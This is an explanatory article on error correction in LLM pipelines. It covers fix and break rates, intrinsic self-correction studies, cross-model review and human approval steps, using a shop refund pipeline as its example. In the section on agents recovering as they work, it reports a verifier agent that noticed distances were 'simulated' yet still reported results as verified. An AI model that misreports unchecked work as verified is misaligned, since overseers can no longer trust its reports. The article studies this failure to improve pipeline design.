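# Human Feedback and Model Self-Correction in LLM Pipelines: How Much Autonomy to Allow

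## How errors arise in a pipeline and who can correct them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to respond to text with text. Most people know LLMs as chatbots, where the person who asks a question reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An LLM pipeline is a series of steps in which one or more models produce outputs that later steps or the outside world use. There may be no person reading those outputs, and a later step will use a wrong output the same way as a right one. Whoever builds the pipeline therefore has to decide in advance whether errors will be corrected by a person, the model itself, an automatic check, or nobody.

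### One pipeline, step by step

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a small pipeline that collects new messages from a Gmail inbox every fifteen minutes. A model sorts them into categories such as high priority, inquiry or billing. A model then writes a reply using a prompt written for that category. The pipeline saves the reply as a draft in the original thread, and a person decides whether to send it.

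Suppose a shop goes further and lets a pipeline handle refund requests from start to finish. A model first reads the customer's message and the order record, then drafts a reply with a refund amount. Ordinary code can confirm that the order number exists and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. A second model, serving as an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares outputs), checks the reply against the shop's refund policy. If either check finds a problem, the first model receives the objection and revises its draft. Finally, the pipeline sends the email and pays the refund.

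*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the draft, check and revise stages to medicine, where the first model is the patient, a critic diagnoses the problem and a refining model treats it. The shop has fixed the order of these stages in advance, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a "workflow". If the shop instead gave a model access to the order database, the payment system and the mail server and told it to clear the inbox, the model would choose its own steps, making it an agent. Both count as pipelines, but the agent is harder to check because nobody can list its steps beforehand.

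Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use three terms from dependable computing. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. Suppose the model reads 03/05 on an order as 5 March when the shop means 3 May. That misreading is the fault. The pipeline now carries a wrong purchase date, which is the error, and uses it to draft a refusal of a refund that the shop owes. The failure occurs when the refusal is sent. Until then, any check that compares the date with the order record can still prevent it. Such a check is necessary because, as Tang and colleagues point out, an LLM step can execute successfully and still produce unreliable output.

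### How small errors add up

If each step in a ten-step pipeline is correct 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Nearly one run in five contains a mistake, although no single step looks bad. In general, N steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability p^N, which drops quickly as N grows. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the results for steps that are correct 99% of the time, where 90.4% of ten-step runs succeed and 36.6% of hundred-step runs do.

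The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If the same 2% of messages, such as those in Portuguese, cause every step to fail, 98% of runs have no errors. If no two failures ever occur in the same run, only 80% of ten-step runs have no errors. The formula's 82% for ten steps is therefore close to the worst case. For a hundred steps at 99%, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99%, so the formula's 36.6% is a rough guide at best. Wang and colleagues call the formula "only a baseline" for this reason.

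*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an exact formula for the probability that every step in a pipeline succeeds. It multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. The formula holds regardless of how failures at different steps depend on one another. A builder can therefore multiply the steps' success rates if each is measured only on runs in which all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates gives an approximation.

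The formula also treats every mistake as final, although a later step may repair it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repair with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without any recovery, about 10% of runs survive a hundred steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, and they are optimistic in one respect, because adding recovery leaves the rate of new errors at 3%, as if a corrector never spoiled correct work.

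### Who can do the correcting

The most convenient corrector is the model that made the mistake. Intrinsic self-correction means that a model revises its own answer with no information from outside itself, and its record is mixed. Everything else relies on external feedback, which is information about an output from outside the model: a test result, a retrieved document, another model's critique, a person's comment. Human feedback is external feedback that a person gives while the pipeline runs. (Researchers also use the phrase for the ratings from which a model learns during training, which is a separate matter.)

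The refund example shows why the source of a correction matters. If the model is asked to look again, it sees the same message with the same ambiguous date and may well misread the date again. Code can supply information the model lacked by taking the date from the database in an unambiguous format. A person may know that the manager extended the return window over Christmas and never wrote it down.

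Checks also differ in how reliable a pass is. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks them by how far they can run unattended and give the same answer twice. Deterministic tests, which a program either passes or fails, come first. Next come rules about the text, such as a required format, and then slow evidence from the field, such as a customer's response. An LLM judge is fourth because its score is an opinion. A person comes last, and Macedo classes that step as supervision rather than automated verification. The ranking doesn't measure knowledge of the task, and many builders would trust a person most to correct errors.

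### What a correction step gains and loses

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists four possible results when any corrector follows the first draft: a right answer stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong answer becomes right or stays wrong. Two rates are enough to describe all four. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the corrector makes right. The break rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

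Let p be the share of outputs that are right at the start. The wrong ones make up 1 − p, and the corrector repairs a share f of them, which adds (1 − p)f. It also spoils a share b of the right ones, which takes away pb. Hence:

share right after correction = p + (1 − p)f − pb

A corrector that fixes 30% of wrong outputs and breaks 5% of right ones can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on what share of the drafts it receives are wrong.

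| Right at the start | Gained by fixing | Lost by breaking | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.0 points | 3.0 points | 69.0% |
| 80% | 6.0 points | 4.0 points | 82.0% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.75 points | about 91.8% |
| 98% | 0.6 points | 4.9 points | 93.7% |

A corrector can do more harm than good when most first drafts are already right. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are right, the corrector repairs 15 of the 50 wrong ones but damages about 48 of the right ones.

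The gain equals the loss when p is f/(f + b), which for these rates is about 86%. The corrector raises accuracy if it starts below that figure and lowers it if it starts above. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) proves that accuracy over repeated rounds converges to this same break-even figure. With f at 30% and b at 5%, each round closes 35% of the remaining gap to break-even, so a pipeline that starts at 80% rises to 82% and then to about 83%, while one that starts at 95% falls to about 92% and then to about 90%. The proof considers a single question and assumes that each round starts from the latest answer alone, which keeps the two rates constant. Over a mixed batch, the fix rate would probably fall from round to round because the easy errors are fixed first.

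The damage compounds across steps. If the same corrector runs after every step of the ten-step pipeline, each step's accuracy drops from 98% to 93.7%, and the share of runs with no mistake drops from 82% to about 52%, again assuming independence. A corrector that fixes 30% of wrong outputs must break no more than about one in 160 right outputs to avoid lowering the accuracy of a 98% step.

All of this applies to human and model correctors alike. A reviewer who remembers last year's refund policy and changes a correct reply to match it adds to the break rate just as a model would. People may well have better fix and break rates than models on a given task, but they still introduce errors, and a builder who counts only the errors that reviewers fix will miss the ones they introduce.

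One way to lower a high break rate is to revise fewer outputs. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits each rate into two factors by adding a trigger, such as a low confidence score, that decides which outputs are revised. The fix rate becomes the share of wrong outputs that the trigger selects, times the share of those that the corrector repairs. The break rate becomes the share of right outputs selected, times the share of those that the corrector spoils. Suppose the trigger selects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and the corrector repairs half of the first group and spoils half of the second. That gives the familiar fix rate of 30% and break rate of 5%. With the same corrector, a stricter trigger might select 40% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. The fix rate then falls to 20% and the break rate to 1%, which raises the break-even point from 86% to about 95%. When a rule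 or a confidence score sends the selected outputs to a person, the process is called escalation.

### Improving an output and stopping an action

The formula counts every wrong output equally, whether it is a clumsy sentence or a $10,000 payment to a stranger. That is tolerable for drafts but a poor guide to actions. The term "human oversight" covers both. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) includes under it both overwriting inaccurate outputs and stopping a system's operation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace this mixture to three fields. The role of preventing unintended harm comes from aviation, the role of authorizing consequential actions from autonomous weapons, and the role of providing responses as training material from machine learning. The user of an AI agent may now have all three roles at once.

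Two jobs in a running pipeline should be kept separate. One is to improve an output, as when a reviewer corrects the date in a draft reply and rewrites its second paragraph before it goes to the customer. Fix rate and break rate measure how well this works.

The other job is to stop a harmful action, usually through an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action, such as paying $240 to a particular card. Refusing stops a wrong payment but does not determine the right one. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer or automatic check stops. If 10 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong and the reviewer's catch rate is 60%, four wrong refunds go out. If the reviewer also refuses 2% of the 990 good ones, about 20 customers wait for money the shop owes them. A catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing the share of good items refused.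 It is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many bad items went unnoticed. Testers address this with seeded faults, errors they add deliberately to see whether the reviewer or check catches them.

Some designs let one person both approve and correct the work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests a plain approve-or-reject choice for straightforward actions, but says that it may be more productive to let the person edit an agent's plan before approving it. It says approval matters most before irreversible steps such as deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Approval has to come before these steps because rejecting a payment after it has been made has no effect, whereas a reviewer can still improve a stored draft later.

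The person must also be able to affect the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) dismisses "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Even a working button does little good if the person approves outputs without reading them, as people often do.

### How much to leave to the pipeline

With a human in the loop, the pipeline waits for a person at set points before continuing. With a human on the loop, it runs without waiting while a person watches and can step in. A third option is to have no person involved while it runs. Other schemes distinguish more levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five, named after the user's role. At the most autonomous level, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives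 and reviews overall performance. This arrangement scales well, but the person notices individual harm late.

A single pipeline can mix these. The shop might require approval for refunds above $100, let smaller ones through while a supervisor monitors them, and have the pipeline sort messages without oversight. The shop can also limit what the pipeline can do, which IMDA treats separately from how freely it decides. A pipeline that can only read the order database cannot send a wrong payment, whether or not anyone supervises it.

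Autonomy makes the pipeline faster, lets it handle more requests, and saves wages. If the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each, review takes about 33 hours of work every day, and a customer who writes at midnight waits until morning. Automatic correction has drawbacks too. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) warns that loops of drafting and evaluation multiply the text a model must process and add time, and advises builders to skip them when first attempts are already good enough. The accounting rule gives another reason to skip them, since at that level of quality the loop may make the outputs worse.

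The high volume of requests that makes autonomy attractive also increases the risk. As Macedo puts it, "Running a loop unattended is also erring unattended." If the date misreading affects one request in twenty, the shop sends 100 wrong replies in a day, and a supervisor who checks the dashboard each evening finds out after they have all been sent.

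## Letting the model correct its own work

Intrinsic self-correction usually has three steps. The model answers, is asked to find problems in its answer, and then writes a new answer using the critique. Some versions combine critique and revision in one prompt, while others repeat the loop several times.

### Where the early gains came from

Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, runs critique and revision in a loop. In one test, a model had to write text using a list of given concepts, and self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced this gain to the critique prompt, which contained fuller task instructions than the first prompt. When they put full instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.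 A builder can run the same check by moving all the requirements in the critique prompt into the first prompt and seeing whether the loop still helps.

Experiments on two other methods, RCI and Reflexion, had a different problem. They used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without the answer key. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

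| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key keeps right answers from going back to the model, so the break rate is zero and any fix rate above zero raises accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that guessed at random among the untried options, and stopped when the key marked a guess correct, would raise GPT-3.5's 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. GPT-3.5 itself reached 89.7%, so the experiment provides very little evidence about its ability to find mistakes.

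Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 abandoned many right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them. The drop in accuracy varied with the wording of the request. One round of self-correction with each of three critique prompts lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score on this test from 84% to 81.5%, 74.5% and 81.5% respectively.

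### What newer models fix and break

Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning questions, expert-level questions and word games. The logic puzzles are SAT problems, which list conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and the model has to find values that satisfy every condition. The reasoning questions come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which has both multiple-choice and written-answer tasks. The expert-level questions are the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

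In each cell of the table below, the first number is the percentage of all answers that went from wrong to right, and the second is the percentage that went from right to wrong.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, written | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +32.5 / −2.1 | +12.7 / −4.1 | +8.5 / −9.75 | +9.0 / −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +17.9 / 0 | +9.9 / −6.8 | +12.75 / −13.25 | +11.0 / −8.5 |
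| DeepSeek V3.1 | +14.5 / −0.4 | +14.1 / −2.4 | +7.0 / −3.25 | +15.0 / −8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +22.6 / −0.4 | +14.8 / −9.6 | +15.5 / −9.75 | +15.5 / −8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | +3.0 / 0 | +1.8 / −0.4 | +4.0 / −2.93 | +10.56 / −9.32 |

"Gemini Pro" means Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE and Gemini 3 Pro on the other three tests, because Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview partway through the experiments.

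On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10.56 percentage points and lost 9.32, a net gain of 1.24. The percentages fit a set of 161 questions on which the model fixed 17 of its 106 wrong answers (16%) and broke 15 of its 55 right ones (27%). The net gain is therefore two questions, which is not statistically significant. Under the accounting rule from the previous section, those rates break even at a starting accuracy of 37%. The result is close to zero because the model started near that point, at 34%.

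On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 35.0% accuracy, just above its break-even point of about 34%, and revision lowered its score to 34.5%. It fixed 51 of the 400 answers and broke 53. Revision therefore changed whether the answer was right on 104 questions, though the overall scores alone would suggest it had done almost nothing.

When Haiku revised its answers on HLE, it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose from 11% to 13.5%, but only because it had started with 178 wrong answers and corrected enough of them to make up for the loss. A revision step like this is closer to answering the question again from scratch than to correcting the first answer.

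On SAT, by contrast, Haiku fixed nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and broke none of its right ones. Gemini 3 Pro also broke none, and it fixed all of its wrong answers, though these were only 3% of the total. Finding the right values for a SAT puzzle is hard, but checking them is easy. The model can go through the conditions one at a time, and a careful check gives it no reason to change a right answer.

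Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH, which has 23 sub-tasks. Two LLM judges rated how easy each sub-task's answers are to verify, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The gain also correlated with how much reasoning a sub-task needs, at 0.54. Self-correction raised scores by 7.9 points on word sorting but lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendation. These correlations use averages over five models, which makes the pattern look more consistent than it is for any one model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation with verifiability was only 0.13.

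In the refund pipeline, a model could usefully recheck whether the refund exceeds the price on the order, since it has both numbers. It would probably gain much less from rechecking whether the apology sounds sincere. But self-correction works best on tasks whose answers are as easy to check as a SAT puzzle's, and builders are least likely to need it there. A few lines of ordinary code can usually check those answers too, without the risk of misreading a condition.

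*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains, including for methods that Huang and colleagues had criticised. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine added 5 points on GSM8K and 22 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Before any correction, however, the models averaged 18.6% on GPQA, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, since its questions normally have four options. The first prompt was probably weak, and some of the 22 points may have come from repairing its effects. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes the dispute over intrinsic self-correction as unresolved.

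### Why a model misses its own errors

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by testing models on the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, both in the user's message and in their own partly written reply, which they then continued. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but let it stand in their own reply.

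Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

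Adding the single word "Wait" after the erroneous reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The likely reason is the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however", in training datasets. The typical example contained none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most models have therefore been trained on many polished answers and few in which the writer notices a mistake halfway through, so they rarely begin a correction by themselves, and adding "Wait" begins one for them.

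Every reply in this experiment contained an error, so the results measure how often adding "Wait" helps but not how often it makes a model abandon a right answer. They therefore don't justify adding it after every reply. The trick also requires an interface that lets the builder write the start of the model's reply, which most closed models don't offer.

The blind spot may also explain fewer real mistakes than the 64.5% suggests, because Tsui planted the errors in that experiment. When he took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught those errors, but they may well have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared.

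Correction can also fail at different stages. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides it into detecting an error, locating it and repairing it. Li gave 500 maths problems to each of three older models, DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, then asked them about the answers they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and repaired 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and repaired 29%, which suggests that it often solved the problem again correctly without identifying a mistake. Both did worse when they were first asked to point to the faulty step, probably because they often pointed to the wrong one.

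Li also argues that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper, but his evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Li also writes that hints about the location of the error hurt every model, although DeepSeek-Chat improved from five repairs to eight in his own figures. Because he tested only wrong answers, he could not measure a break rate, and a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% on his detection test.

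### A fresh session or a different model

If a model is more critical of an error when it appears to come from someone else, a builder could remove the conversation in which the model wrote the work, so that the reviewer sees only the finished text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them either in the original session or in a new one.

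The score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh one. This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a new session for a single review, and asking for a second review in the same conversation is a poor use of money.

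The first version of Song's paper made a stronger claim for fresh sessions. Song later found that the records of one same-session run might not be genuine model output, removed that run, and averaged all the remaining runs instead of relying on the first. After these changes, the advantage of a fresh session over a single self-review was no longer significant. The errors were also planted, so the experiment cannot show whether a fresh session reveals the model's natural mistakes. Going by Tsui's figures of 4.3% to 10.8%, it would probably reveal some, but not many.

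A different model might find errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Only 35 of the 85 errors were found by both Claude and GPT-5.4, so each model found many that the other missed.

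The mixed pair may have done well because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, rather than because mixing models helps. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude did at reviewing Claude's work. The 56.7% is also the highest result among the available combinations of runs, and the lowest was 44.7%. The type of work seemed to matter too, since every outside reviewer beat Claude on documents but Claude beat them all on code.

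Outside reviewers make their own errors. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to the reviewer's training, and most of these were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. A person reading the review can dismiss such a claim, but if the pipeline passes it straight to a model to fix, the model may delete a correct paragraph. Even Claude's fresh reviews averaged 3.1 findings per piece that matched no planted error, against 1.4 that did. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real defects, but a builder who applies every finding automatically runs a large risk of raising the break rate.

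### Tests and tools

Tests identify which answers are wrong, which neither a new session nor a new model can do by itself. Suppose a model writes a function for calculating refunds and the pipeline runs it on 20 past orders. If all 20 amounts match, the pipeline keeps the function. If the amount for order 14 is wrong, the model receives the order, the expected amount and the amount its function returned, and tries again. A good test protects right answers from revision, as the answer key did in the early experiments, but does so legitimately. It also gives the model a specific fact to work with.

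Tie and colleagues tested Reflexion, one of the methods that had relied on the answer key, with and without external tools such as web search. Averaged over several models, first answers on GSM8K were right 86.5% of the time. Reflexion lowered this to 67.6% without tools and raised it to 89.9% with them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.5% without tools and rose to 88.0% with them.

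They also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed wrong answers and broke right ones on three difficult tests. With Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that would expose errors in its draft, answers them and then revises. It fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. With RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the answer to agree with it, the model fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%. By the accounting rule, Chain-of-Verification stops helping once about 84% of first answers are right, and RARR stops helping at about 91%. The samples were small, roughly 100 questions per test before a few exclusions, so the exact figures could easily change.

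Tools can mislead a model too. CRITIC, another method that uses them, scored 9 points below the baseline on GSM8K. When Tie and colleagues sorted the failures of self-correction on two of the benchmarks, they attributed 22% to outdated or incorrect evidence the model had retrieved. A faulty test can also mislead a model, which may break a correct function to make the test pass. Even a sound test doesn't check the cases it leaves out. If none of the 20 past orders used a gift card, the function may pass and still pay gift-card refunds to the wrong place.

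### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also put corrections into the training data. Tsui trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained errors and corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it seems to have learned to correct itself more generally. Reasoning models, whose training includes far more such text, had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

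Reasoning models therefore do much of their self-correction before they answer, so fewer errors remain for an extra round to catch. Tie and colleagues saw only marginal gains when they added correction methods to DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model that Stav and colleagues tested, gained 1.4 points on the written part of BBEH, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained nearly 12. A builder who switches to a reasoning model should retest any existing critique loop, since it may now add cost with very little benefit.

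Specialised training has produced less consistent results. Tie and colleagues compared several models trained to correct their own work, and one scored about 16 points below the baseline on GSM8K while another scored nearly 28 above it. But they used a single baseline for models of different sizes and makers. The best performer was built on a model designed for mathematics and would probably have beaten that baseline without this training.

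### Agents that recover as they work

An agent gets more chances to notice a mistake than a model that answers a question, because it sees the results of its actions. If it types a city into the wrong field, the next screenshot shows the error. The screenshot is external feedback, so fixing the error does not count as intrinsic self-correction, even though no person stepped in.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web and using desktop programs. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in a set of computer-use tasks and 32.8% in a set of web tasks. Typical recoveries took two or three steps, although the longest took 78. On the computer-use tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

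Partial recovery helped surprisingly little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. One uncorrected error often ruins a task, however many others the agent fixes. Agents probably recover more often and succeed more often on easier tasks, so these figures do not prove that recovery caused the higher completion rate.

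Agents often fail even though they have the information they need. Wang and colleagues, whose model of contaminated runs appeared in the previous section, also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Even when something flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form.

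Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs, so their results cannot show how often agents recover and do not conflict with those of Duan and colleagues. The systems were also fairly old, and an LLM annotated the runs without a human check. But the pattern fits other evidence. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to notice and repair their deviations, cites a benchmark in which agents handled their own errors worse than errors from outside.

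Another remedy is to save the agent's state at intervals and go back when it gets stuck. *AgentRewind* (2026) reports that returning to a checkpoint and trying a different path raised success rates across several models. The different path matters because an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failures, mostly because the mistake was already in the plan or the instructions. Restoring the agent's memory also doesn't reverse actions it has already taken, such as paying a refund.

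### When self-correction is a sound choice

Self-correction suits tasks where the model's first answers are often wrong and it can check them against something it already has, such as a list of conditions or the figures in an order record. On a step that is already 98% accurate, self-correction would do more harm than good, even with RARR's low break rate.

By rereading its work, a model can find that it added two amounts incorrectly, but it cannot obtain information that must be looked up or come from a person. Tie and colleagues found that, on a set of maths problems, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75% but used about two and a half times as much text as a plain answer. It may be better to use the extra calls to generate independent answers and take a majority vote. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, this method scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of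 the same model scored 83.0%.

Builders should give little weight to a model's approval of its own work when a wrong action would be expensive. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku accepted nine out of ten of its own wrong answers. A newer model would probably do better, but a builder should measure how much better before letting it approve a payment.

The most common failure in the self-correction loop is over-revision, in which the model changes answers that were fine. Comparing the number of drafts changed with the number that were wrong can reveal it. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the model changes 30% of all drafts, at least two-thirds of its changes were to correct drafts. Each of those changes is a new error if the task has a single right answer, but on a task such as writing emails, many may be harmless rewording, and someone has to read a sample to find out.

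Stav and colleagues saw an extreme case in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick the right words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues when asked to reconsider them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Yet Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose. A high rate of change is a reason to check the revisions, but it doesn't prove that they are bad.

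Falling accuracy from one round to the next is clearer evidence. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89%, and a builder who saw the first drop should not have run the second round. Telling the model that it may leave an answer alone is sensible but not enough. In the BBEH critique prompt, Haiku was instructed to flag only specific, demonstrable errors and otherwise to reply "No errors found", yet it still changed 53 right answers to wrong ones on the multiple-choice part. It is safer for the pipeline to keep the first answer unless a test or a record contradicts it.

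## Adding human feedback and measuring what it gains

The direct way to measure what a person's feedback adds is to run the same system with and without it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) did this for single answers, and other studies have done it for whole pipelines. The feedback usually helped. It is much less clear that adding a person helps when the model is already better than them at the task.

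### Revising wrong answers with and without feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests from real chatbot users, such as programming problems, maths questions and logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash then made four wrong versions of each answer. It swapped a cause with its effect in the first, and replaced a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one in the second. In the third it reversed a piece of logic, such as the condition for installing a program, and in the fourth it removed a crucial detail, so that a command for deleting inactive accounts might delete every account.

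Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback, imitating a hurried user with remarks such as "Other way around, X causes Y." Because it had planted the errors, it could identify exactly what was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every wrong answer, once with the feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded whether each revision had fixed the planted error. The table gives the percentage fixed.

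| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The two middle rows come from samples of 400 answers. The paper's text gives different figures for Qwen, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, but those in the table match the averages of the paper's results for the four kinds of error. The table's figures for Qwen may still cover fewer than 2,000 answers, because a gain of 31.6 points on 2,000 answers would require at least 632 errors fixed only with feedback, and the paper reports 574.

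All the answers started out wrong, so these percentages are fix rates. Full feedback raised Qwen's fix rate by far more points than Gemini's, but Gemini had far fewer errors left after working alone. Full feedback fixed 68% of Gemini's remaining errors and 62% of Qwen's.

The experiment could not measure a break rate, so it probably understates how useful feedback is. A person who comments only on wrong answers also keeps the model from revising right ones. Suppose 950 of a shop's 1,000 draft replies are right, and a reviewer comments on 30 of the 50 wrong drafts and, by mistake, on 10 right ones. If the model fixes 80% of those 30 wrong drafts and spoils all 10 right ones, the number of right drafts rises from 950 to 964. The corrector in the first section's example, which revised every draft, would lower it to about 918.

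Even telling a model only that its answer was wrong helped on average. But when Gemini had to correct a swapped cause and effect, this feedback lowered its fix rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. The group had only about 100 answers, so the drop could be chance. It is also plausible that a model given only "Nope" changes something that was right and leaves the error in place.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 real conversations, where the feedback came from users. Feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Before the test, the researchers had used a model to remove about half of the feedback because it expressed only one user's preference, such as asking for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. A model can hardly guess such preferences, so feedback would probably have made a bigger difference in those cases.

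The results for real conversations are much less reliable than those for planted errors. Nobody had established what was wrong with the original answers, so the grader judged only whether a revision addressed the user's remark, which favours a model that has read the remark. The researchers also checked a sample of the grades by hand and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The human annotators could not rule out that some revisions had introduced new errors elsewhere in the answer.

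### Why an LLM judge may miss the improvement

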